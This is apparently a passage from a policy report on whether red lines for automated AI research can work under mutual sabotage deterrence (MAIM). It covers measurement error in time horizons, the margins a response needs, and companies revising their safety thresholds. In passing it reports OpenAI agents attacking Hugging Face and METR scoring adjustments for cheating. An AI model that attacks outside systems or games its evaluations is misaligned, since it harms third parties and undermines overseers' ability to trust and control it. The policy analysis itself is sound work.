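The objection has five steps:

1. The tools for automating AI research spread quickly between companies and across borders.
2. Several American and Chinese laboratories will therefore pass any given threshold within a short span.
3. By then, the state making the threat will host laboratories that have passed it too.
4. Sabotaging one foreign laboratory would leave the others at work and invite sabotage at home.
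5. The rival knows this and does not believe the threat.

Critics have made most of these points separately, but none seems to have published the whole argument. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that the gap between the United States and China was only about six months from 2022 to 2025, and they think China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a laggard can imitate a leader's model by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop "ostensibly harmless activity" by a nuclear-armed rival. Automated research would presumably look even more harmless to a government whose own companies were doing it.

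American companies sell their coding agents to almost anyone. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Anyone with enough hardware can run and modify these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. Other developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

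American firms also use Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, these models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models supplied 57% of the tokens that American firms used there in one July week. That figure probably overstates the Chinese share of American use, because it leaves out firms that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of the work is also routine. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, says it gives "lower-level work" to the Chinese model Kimi. Still, a million tokens of output cost about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, so a laboratory with a small budget can now afford to hand a lot of programming to AI.

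This openness may not last. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* describes one developer's retreat from open weights, although Axios still counted a MiniMax model among the five open-weight leaders in July. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Chinese AI conference, mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models, though laboratory leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their models. If the best Chinese models stayed private, fewer laboratories elsewhere would reach a threshold soon after the leaders, but the American and Chinese leaders could still reach it together.

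A state can deter others from doing what it does itself. The United States has nuclear weapons and still tries to stop Iran from building them. But when many laboratories and states cross a threshold together, threats weaken because compliance becomes less attractive.

By the earlier condition, a threat deters the rival when p × G − C < V. If success is worth 100 to the rival and has a 50% chance, and the threatened sabotage would do 30 in damage, defiance is worth 20. If the state making the threat has held its own laboratories back, complying preserves the rival's position, which might be worth 40, so the rival complies. If that state has already crossed the line, complying leaves the rival behind, which might be worth nothing, so the rival defies the same threat.

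A strike also achieves less when there are many targets. Suppose four laboratories in a rival state have passed the threshold, and each has an independent 30% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. Sabotaging one laboratory lowers this only to 66%, whereas sabotaging a state's only laboratory would lower the chance from 30% to zero. If the four depend on the same breakthrough and so succeed or fail together, sabotaging one doesn't lower the chance at all. The attacker could attack all four at once, or the chip supply they share, but that would be a much larger attack and much closer to war.

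A defender of MAIM can answer that the objection assumes both sides have already crossed the threshold. The threats are mutual, so if they work, neither side crosses and there is no joint violation. That is correct, but mutual restraint requires each government to restrain its own companies and trust the other to do the same before either side has crossed. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's proclamation that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which gives Beijing little reason to expect American restraint.

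### Research automation at Chinese laboratories

A joint crossing requires Chinese laboratories to be close behind in research automation as well as model quality. Their public claims suggest that they are trying hard. VentureBeat reported MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model handled 30% to 50% of its own development workflow. The model runs an agent that works with MiniMax's reinforcement-learning team every day. According to The Decoder, the agent searches the literature, tracks experiments, debugs, analyses metrics and fixes code.

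The MiniMax figure is higher than the 26% of Anthropic's research work that Claude led in August. But CIW points out that the MiniMax figure covers operational tasks such as monitoring pipelines and rerunning evaluations, and that M2.7 scored lower than its predecessor on at least one coding test. An intelligence service that simply compared the two percentages would conclude that MiniMax had overtaken Anthropic, which is very unlikely.

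A weaker laboratory could be the first to cross some thresholds. China AI Dispatch's *Closed in Code* describes ForgeTrain, a system for training AI models, released by the team behind the Chinese MiniCPM models. AI wrote all of its code. People built the testing environment and set the benchmarks for correctness and speed, and the AI then worked without intervention until its code passed. If the red line were "AI writes all of the code for a laboratory's training system", a team far from the frontier may have crossed it.

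CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, will put about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising into its next models and a "fully self-training system". DeepSeek, also Chinese, has built software that gives its models more freedom to run code and work through long tasks. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told CNA that American companies still appear several months ahead and have more computing power.

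The two countries also grade automation differently. In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a five-stage road map for AI that improves itself. In the first stage, AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. Later it chooses how to upgrade itself, and in the last stage it keeps refining the methods of improvement. The researchers rank a system by what it decides about its own improvement, while Anthropic rates work by how closely people direct it. An agent that ran a human-designed training procedure for days without supervision would score high on Anthropic's scale but stay in the first stage of the Chinese one. With such different scales, Washington and Beijing could each sincerely report that only the other had crossed the threshold.

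No laboratory seems to have reached the far end of either scale. According to Huxiu's survey *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), nobody had closed the full loop by 21 November. The most advanced results come from agents that rewrite the software around a model and keep the changes. One such system, ELITE, raised its score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% with the same underlying model. Having a model edit its own weights is more experimental. One method raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on unfamiliar mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, but smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Laboratories with few chips should find the software changes easier to copy, so a joint crossing is more plausible for this kind of automation than for full recursion.

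Chinese laboratories may also not recognise the line. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that they may already be doing things that Silicon Valley would call precursors to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without thinking of them that way, because they understand the term differently. For a threat to work, a rival has to know which of its activities the threat covers. The misunderstanding is probably shrinking among researchers. The September road map uses the American vocabulary, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. It is less clear whether Chinese officials, who would have to respond to a threat, think in the same terms.

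### Whether anyone could tell who crossed first

If laboratories cross the threshold at nearly the same time, a state that threatens whoever crosses first needs some way to tell who was first. A state accused of crossing will want to show that it was only following others.

Consider a red line drawn on a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. In doublings, the width of that interval is

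log₂(55 / 8.5) ≈ 2.7.

The uncertainty about a single leading model is 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at roughly the recent pace of one doubling every four months. Published estimates put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, so the uncertainty is nearly three times as large as the lag that a measurement would have to detect.

Suppose the red line is a horizon of 20 hours. If Mythos Preview's true horizon is 8.5 hours, models will need about five more months to reach the line. If it is 55 hours, the leading models passed the line almost six months earlier. Now suppose the true horizon is 16 hours and a Chinese model is four months behind, at 8 hours. If the Chinese model's interval had the same proportions as Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, it would run from about 4 to 28 hours. Both intervals include 20 hours, so the estimates alone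 would not show whether either country had crossed the line, or which had crossed first.

The result does not depend much on the assumed pace. If horizons doubled every three months, the interval would still cover about eight months of progress. Horizons would have to double every six weeks for the uncertainty to shrink to the size of the lag.

The calculation has limits, and one of them favours MAIM. When METR tests two models on the same tasks, some of the error is shared. If the tasks are too easy, for example, both horizons come out too long, but the ratio between them may still be about right. The order of two models can therefore be clearer than their separate intervals suggest, even when nobody knows when either one crossed the threshold. Mythos Preview was also near the upper end of what METR could measure, so a test with more long tasks would probably give a narrower range.

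The comparison has other limits. METR's tasks mostly involve software, which is only part of AI research. Shared errors cancel only if somebody tests both models the same way, and no foreign government can do that with a model that a laboratory keeps for itself. The lag between laboratories may also be longer than the lag between their released models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a Chinese model that trails the released version by four months is seven months behind. A seven-month lag is large for strategy, though still shorter than 11 months.

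Rendall and colleagues argue more broadly that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about its effect on the balance of power. When several laboratories are close to a line, each government can honestly interpret the evidence in its own favour.

### A trigger based on the gap between rivals

MAIM's defenders reasonably reply that states should care about how far ahead a rival is, whatever its level of automation. One defender, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argues that the capability gap between nations decides whether a rival's AI gravely endangers a state. If both sides were highly confident that the gap would stay small throughout, they would have less reason to sabotage each other. On this view, crossing the threshold together is good news, because it removes much of the motive for an attack along with the credibility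 of the threat.

The reply fits the original proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which is a claim about the gap between states. The reply also fits the argument in *Against racing to AGI* against a decisive advantage. If AI advances through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29. The reply also addresses the problem of the guilty deterrer, because a state that has automated its own research still has an obvious reason to fear being left far behind, so a rival can believe its threat.

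But the same commenter says that if progress accelerates during a recursion, a small gap in time may become a large gap in capability. Suppose that a leader crosses a threshold four months before its rival and immediately begins to progress ten times as fast. In those four months, it makes 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace. When the rival crosses and speeds up equally, it is still four months behind on the calendar, but 40 months behind in capability, measured at the old pace.

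The table repeats this calculation for other speedups. Its last column gives the longest delay between the two crossings that would keep the lead within six months of progress at the old pace, which is about how far behind China has been in recent years.

| Pace of progress after crossing | Lead when a rival four months behind crosses | Longest delay for a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times the old pace | 5.4 months | 4.4 months |
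| 2 times | 8 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 18 days |

Whether rivals have crossed "together" therefore depends on how much faster progress becomes. At the modest speedups in the first two rows, a gap of a few months is tolerable, and the defence from small gaps mostly holds. At ten times the old pace, even a one-month gap would be too large to reassure the slower rival. The table exaggerates the jump, because automation speeds up research gradually and the slower rival would already be gaining speed before it crossed. It also leaves out the limits that experiments and computing power may place on the leader.

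Theft could close the gap, at least for a while. The commenter counts stealing a rival's model weights as a kind of sabotage, because it reduces the rival's relative advantage. *Against racing to AGI* says that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that the top two would be very hard to reach within a few months. In the tenfold case, one month after the leader crossed the threshold, the slower rival would be about 13 months behind, measured at the old pace of progress. If it then stole the leader's current model, it would have equally capable AI. But it would have to put the model to work quickly, since the leader would make another ten months' worth of progress in every month of delay. Distillation would help less, because outsiders cannot collect answers from a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

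Anyone who steals a model also needs chips to run it. Practitioners told Asia Society that Huawei's accelerators are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and Chinese companies still train their best models largely on foreign hardware that they reach through offshore partners. If two laboratories fully automated their research on the same day with the same model, but one had ten times the computing power, that laboratory could run ten times as many automated researchers, and a gap could open even though neither had crossed the threshold first.

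A limit on the gap would also be a flawed rule for deterrence, because a leader could cross the line when its rival slowed down. If the United States cut off China's access to offshore chips, American laboratories could end up in violation without changing their research. Only the state that is behind could invoke the rule, so the leader would still need another trigger to deter a laggard from attempting a sudden recursion. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself does not rely on the gap alone. In one of its scenarios, Beijing treats an American project's recursion as a severe escalation even though it hardly shifts the balance of power.

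Someone would still have to measure the gap. Even if shared errors cancelled nine-tenths of the 11-month uncertainty in the METR example, about a month would remain, which is longer than the 18 days that matter at a tenfold pace. The commenter's condition, that both sides are highly confident the gap will stay small, is hardest to meet when progress is fastest, which is also when it matters most.

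A small gap between the leaders would not reassure other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals or stealing their best models. If the United States and China crossed the threshold together, each might feel safer from the other, but Russia would face two leaders pulling away from it.

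Crossing the threshold together would not reduce the fear of losing control either. The commenter says that states also have reason to act when a rival seems likely to lose control of its AI, and that danger grows with the number of laboratories attempting a recursion. If three laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of losing control during a recursion, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 14%. A state that did not fear falling behind could still want to stop two of them, but if it ran the third, it would be threatening the others over a risk it was taking itself.

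## Setting a threshold too early or too late

States could reduce the chance of several laboratories crossing a threshold together by agreeing on it while all of them were still well below it. But they would have to guess which activities would turn out to be dangerous, and they might forbid harmless work. If they waited until the danger was clear, they might have too little time to act.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to justify the change. By the time they know the effects, industries depend on the technology, and changing course has become slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the worst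 problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

AI research automation has followed the same pattern. A government that studied coding agents in the summer of 2025 would have had little reason to restrict anything, because in the best experiment, METR's trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. Within a year, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and companies that do no AI research were relying on similar tools.

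Collingridge was thinking of societies that regulate their own industries, where late control is harder but usually still possible. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose the ability to stop its rival, which may by then be able to protect its data centers or make any attack on them suicidal.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues also asked the 25 researchers they interviewed about red lines. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. They also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which helped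 to bring in sceptics. Because the sample was not random, the interviews can show why informed people disagree about red lines but not how many are on each side.

The participants disagreed about whether red lines for automated research were a good idea, and even supporters expected them to be hard to put into practice. Almost all favoured making laboratories more transparent, and five said without much prompting that they preferred transparency to fixed thresholds.

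A precise red line may not track the risk it stands for. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published results, shows how this can happen. A government could have drawn a line at a nearly perfect score, and everyone could have checked it. Models reached that score within fifteen months, and no intelligence explosion followed.

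Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce a line. One laboratory researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify. MAIM avoids part of this problem because a state can sabotage a rival's laboratories without policing them, though it still needs to know what they are doing.

The last worry was that a threshold could be set at the wrong time. A former laboratory researcher said that a line that comes too early could hold back beneficial work, while one that comes too late is useless when people need it. This is almost exactly Collingridge's dilemma, though the researcher didn't name it. A current laboratory researcher thought that setting the line too early was the more likely mistake. If the threshold were the automation of AI research, he said, the world might get there and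 find it "not that big of a deal", and the line would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. He preferred rules that change as people learn more.

### How much warning a recursion would give

The more warning time a state has, the later it can safely draw its line. Warning time is the time between a visible sign of danger and the point when it is too late to respond, similar to breakout time in nuclear policy. Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about how much warning an intelligence recursion would give.

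MIRI's Abecassis notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would run too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. He thinks a state that reacts only once automated researchers are at work has waited until the last possible moment. An acceptable use of AI, such as writing software autonomously, may be only a short step from a decisive one, such as building a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections, which they don't name, put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. They attribute to Abecassis an estimate of days to weeks, although his essay gives no figure.

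Models of research feedback support the view that a recursion could be slow. With the average estimates that Chan and colleagues used, progress took about 17 months to become ten times as fast, and with weaker returns to research it took years. But a rival could not use all of a recursion's duration to act. If a recursion took nine months to produce superintelligence, and a rival needed four months to notice it, two to be sure and one to decide, the rival would have two months left to act. Climbing MAIM's escalation ladder one rung at a time would use up some of those two months.

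The time needed to notice a recursion is probably the largest unknown. In the interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding and research systems for their own use. One laboratory researcher thought the change would be gradual and observable, but he presumably meant observable to people who could see inside a laboratory.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that if full autonomy proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, the transparency measures recommended under MAIM could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This is a sensible response to the objection, but it leaves open how wide the margins have to be.

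### How wide a margin the line needs

Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every D months, and that a state needs R months to detect a crossing, decide what to do and stop the project. While the state is responding, the rival's ability grows by a factor of

2^(R/D).

A rival's ability keeps growing while a response is under way, so the red line must be lower than the dangerous level by at least the factor by which ability grows in that time. If the response takes six months and ability doubles every four, it doubles one and a half times, a factor of about 2.8. If ability doubles every month, the factor is 64.

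| Doubling time of ability | 1-month response | 3-month response | 6-month response | 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

Suppose a state regards a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, as dangerous. With a factor of 2.8, it must draw its line at about 57 hours, which would still permit many useful systems. With a factor of 64, it must draw the line at 2.5 hours. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 said that systems at the time could do software tasks of one to two hours, so a line at 2.5 hours would have been just above the abilities of systems programmers were already paying for. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is far past that line.

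The state also has to assume a doubling time in advance, and the one that matters most is the doubling time after the crossing, when automation may have shortened it. If the state plans for four-month doublings and they turn out to take one month, its margin of 2.8 lasts six weeks instead of six months. If it plans for one-month doublings and they still take four months, its margin of 64 lasts two years, so it threatens to attack a rival about two years before the danger arrives. These two errors illustrate Collingridge's dilemma, and nobody can yet say which doubling time is right.

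Forecasts of when models will reach a given level can be far off. One laboratory researcher in the interviews assumed that time horizons would double every four months and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away, which would put it in spring 2027. But in June 2026, almost a year earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol was past 40 hours under two of METR's three ways of scoring cheating.

The formula assumes a steady pace, but a recursion is dangerous largely because it would speed up. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software efficiency is quicker than the last, and all the doublings after the fourth would take only about six months in total, however many there were. A state that needed six months to respond would therefore have to start by about the fourth doubling, even if it thought the dangerous level was at the tenth or the thirtieth. This is an extreme case,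 because doubling times cannot shrink for ever. If cycles eventually stop getting shorter, as Ord expects, a finite margin is enough, but with a minimum of one month per doubling, a six-month response would still require a margin of a factor of 64.

Measurement error widens the margin further. METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview was 2.7 doublings wide, so its upper end was about 1.35 doublings above the middle. A state that wanted to be safe even if a rival's true ability was at the upper end would need to add those 1.35 doublings to the 1.5 that pass during a six-month response. The margin would rise from a factor of 2.8 to about 7, and a state's estimates from its spies are probably worse than METR's.

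The best reply for MAIM's defenders is to shorten the response time. Even with one-month doublings, a state that could act within a month of a crossing would need only a twofold margin. Hendrycks and Khoja say that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centers, so much of the work could be done before anyone crossed the line. But the state would still have to detect and confirm the crossing, and if it rushed, it would attack more projects by mistake. A very fast response would also leave no time for an escalation ladder.

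Abecassis, by contrast, would set the line much earlier. He suggests deterring the manufacture of advanced chips, or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires, because a rival could monitor these more easily. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also abandon MAIM's promise that ordinary AI development can continue, so it avoids the danger of acting too late but has many of the drawbacks of acting too early.

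### Companies that moved their own thresholds

AI companies have set thresholds for their own models since 2023. Although they know their models better than any foreign government could, they have revised the thresholds repeatedly.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models become more dangerous. The first version, of September 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as one of the thresholds for stricter safeguards. The second version, of October 2024, reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further tests, and introduced two thresholds for AI research. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the other was a dramatic acceleration equivalent to two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year. A revision in March 2025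 gave each of these its own level of safeguards.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Later that year, months after Anthropic weakened this commitment, some METR staff concluded that it had probably passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

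In the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the highest level of risk included a model that could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power that a task needs. The April 2025 version defined that level as either an AI agent that surpassed human research scientists or an improvement worth a whole generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. The second is easier to measure, but it comes late. If "several" means three, the laboratory will have made as much progress as it would have in 15 months at the 2024 pace before it can say that it has crossed the line.

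In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The immediate causes were its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the cyber abilities of its Astra model, not AI research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

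The same episode is also evidence that thresholds can work. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. It also adopted new monitoring that uses about 20% extra computing power on an ongoing basis, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI would probably not have taken these steps if it saw its thresholds only as publicity.

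Revisions can also be made in good faith. Collingridge himself advised making decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, and a company that learns that self-copying is a poor sign of danger ought to change its policy. But a threat deters only if a rival knows in advance what will bring a response, and every revision makes that harder to know. A revision that comes just as the line becomes a burden will also lead the rival to expect another. A state that threatens sabotage would face the same temptation to revise its line, since enforcing it could be far more damaging than delaying a product.

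OpenAI now wants the industry to agree on thresholds before any company reaches them. In an essay on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress and agreement on how far monitoring must improve before developers cross each threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that OpenAI wants to use perplexity to help set common benchmarks.

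Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure is better. It is much better defined than the share of research that AI does, and a laboratory can measure it throughout a training run without waiting to see what the finished model can do. If all developers used the same test text, they could compare results. But perplexity mainly reflects the main training run, and as Abecassis pointed out, models keep gaining abilities through later training and better tools. A laboratory could therefore become much better at automating research with no change in perplexity. Presumably for this reason, OpenAI proposes other evaluations alongside it, but those are again hard to measure. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki himself has said it is getting harder to determine how capable a model is.

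OpenAI also wants the limit on automated research to be international. "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", the company wrote of recursive self-improvement in September, and it opposed pursuing RSI until developers can do so safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It proposed common metrics for progress towards RSI and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). But the standards would bind only the countries that chose to write them into law.

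### If-then thresholds

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a way to prepare for a threshold without acting on it yet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that "pace" is too vague to guide policy and suggests defining it conditionally. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into selling and applying existing AI, or into research on safety and society's defences.

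One advantage of a concrete threshold is that people can agree on it while disagreeing about whether it will ever be reached. Someone who thinks that experiments will always hold research back gives up little by accepting a limit on a tenfold acceleration, because they don't expect one. Fist and colleagues hope that concrete thresholds will allow such compromises.

The response also does much less harm than sabotage, which makes both sides of the dilemma less severe. In the earlier example, the state ignored monthly steps that each did it about 42 units of harm, because responding would have done it 100. If responding had done only 20, the state would have had reason to act in the first month. If the threshold came too early, a company would spend some months on products and safety instead of faster research, which is a tolerable mistake, whereas a mistaken attack on a foreign data center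 might start a war.

A government can also respond more quickly to its own companies. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, to place staff inside the laboratories. If a government learned within days that a company had crossed the threshold, and could order a change within weeks, it would need only a small margin, even if abilities were doubling every month.

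But Fist and colleagues do not say where the thresholds should be. They ask CAISI to work that out with companies and outside evaluators, and offer only illustrative examples. One is a rate of improvement from one model to the next. Others are an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, an AI system making a biological weapon cheap to produce, and AI misbehaviour causing a certain amount of harm. These are closely tied to danger, so they avoid the drift that worried the interviewees, but most would be crossed only once the danger had arrived.

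A limit on the rate of improvement can also trigger a response too late. Fist and colleagues suggest that pacing might only have to prevent a jump like the one that came with Claude Mythos from happening every day, which would allow much faster progress than today's. But a laboratory exceeds a speed limit only once it is moving fast, when any delay in responding matters most. If the limit were one doubling a month, a government that took six months to respond would allow a 64-fold increase.

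Fist and colleagues want the plans ready beforehand because an acceleration could come with "limited warning". They may still overestimate the time available, since they cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, while recent estimates are nearer four. If a response takes six months, seven-month doublings call for a threshold set a factor of 1.8 below the dangerous level. At the faster pace, that margin would last only about three and a half months.

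The proposal is also too vague about consequences to work as a rule for deterrence. A breach would trigger "consideration" of moving resources, and the proposal does not ask the government or the companies to commit to any particular guidelines. That flexibility suits a domestic regulator, who can look into the details, but it would not let a rival predict what would happen if a laboratory crossed the threshold. Fist and colleagues do recommend that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines, which might at least give both governments the same definition of a breach.

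Each government would then need to check that the other was following the guidelines. Fist and colleagues describe possible tools, including meters that use a data center's power consumption to infer what kind of work its chips are doing, and spot checks that rerun a small sample of its computations. None of these tools is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. Fist and colleagues warn that without better tools, pacing could become a pause, because governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centers.

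## The reply that an arbitrary line can still hold

States have kept to arbitrary limits even while fighting each other, and the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). His account gives MAIM's supporters a good reason to think that a red line in AI research could work, even if a state has to guess where to put it because it does not yet understand the danger. It helps them answer critics who say that a rival has little reason to respect a limit that might as well lie somewhere else. It also helps to show which lines would fail.

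### Three complaints in one word

Calling a red line arbitrary may mean that no sharp natural boundary separates what it permits from what it forbids, that the state could have drawn it elsewhere with equally good reason, or that it does not match the harm the state wants to prevent. A line can hold more easily with some of these faults than with others.

The complaint about natural boundaries has the same form as the sorites paradox, which ancient writers credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap. Repeating that step seems to prove that even a million grains are not a heap.

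The conclusion is false, so the reasoning must go wrong somewhere, though philosophers disagree about where. Some hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can discover. Others hold that the word "heap" doesn't settle the number, and that people may set it anywhere that respects the clear cases. On another view, each grain makes it slightly truer that the pile is a heap, so steps too small to notice add up to a complete change. None of these views implies that there are no heaps.

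A laboratory whose staff use autocomplete can differ in kind from one whose agents plan, run and judge every experiment without people, even though letting AI write one more function never turns an ordinary laboratory into an automated one. A critic who denies this only because each step is small would also have to deny that children become adults, since no single day makes a child an adult.

But a threat needs more than clear cases at both ends, because a rival in the unclear middle has to know where the response will come. Lawmakers solve this kind of problem by choosing a line. People don't mature overnight when they turn 18, and until 1971 most American states set the voting age at 21, so the legal age could be different. It still works because everyone knows the number, birth certificates show who has reached it, and courts apply it. The United States and China have no court above them,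 so if one slightly exceeds a limit, the other must decide for itself whether the excess is worth a fight. That the limit could have been a little higher is a reason to let the excess pass.

A line can be sharp without tracking how much harm is done. In August 2012 Barack Obama warned Syria's government that chemical weapons were a red line. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a foreign-policy research organisation, described chemical weapons as especially heinous but the distinction between them and conventional weapons as arbitrary and morally questionable. By then the war had killed tens of thousands of people, nearly all with conventional weapons.

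Lebovic (2016) makes a related criticism of arms control in *Red Lines and Green Lights*. He thinks American policymakers prefer tangible indicators and so pay too little attention to the rival's goals, which determine how much the indicators matter. The share of research done by AI is such an indicator. A government might have more to fear from a laboratory that works for a hostile army and uses AI for 40% of its research than from one that makes office software and uses AI for 80%.

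### Focal points and limits in war

Schelling approached the problem through coordination. He asked a group of people, mostly from New Haven, to imagine having to meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. A focal point is a solution like this, which parties reach without prior agreement because each expects the other to notice it. Trains from New Haven arrived at Grand Central, so each person could guess that the other would think of it, even though it was not the best place to meet.

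Focal points also work when the parties want different things. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two players, A and B, each pick heads or tails without communicating. If both pick heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both pick tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3, and if they differ, neither gets anything. B would prefer tails, yet 15 of the 22 people in B's position picked heads, as did 16 of the 22 in A's. They were right to. Against those A players, a B who picked heads could expect

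16/22 × $2 ≈ $1.45,

and a B who picked tails only

6/22 × $3 ≈ $0.82.

Heads had no advantage except that people usually say it first, and that was enough to make most of the B players settle for the smaller prize.

States at war have a similar problem. Each would like limits that favour its own side, but may prefer an unfavourable limit to none. In the Second World War, both sides had large stocks of poison gas and neither used it on the battlefields of Europe. A 1925 treaty forbade its use, but Schelling thought that the restraint was largely tacit. He listed other rules they might have followed, such as using gas only against soldiers, or only in defence. Some of these might have made more sense, but each would have raised questions about how much gas, where and in what circumstances. "No gas" avoided those questions, so each side could guess that the other would settle on it. A failed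 first attempt to coordinate on a subtler rule might have ruined the chance of any limit.

A limit of "some gas" would also have been hard to enforce. If the two sides had settled on 100 gas shells a day and one of them had fired 110, the other would have had to decide whether ten extra shells justified abandoning the limit. Obama gave up part of the advantage of a "no gas" limit when he warned Syria that the line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". After reports of small attacks in the spring of 2013, officials could argue about whether these were enough to count.

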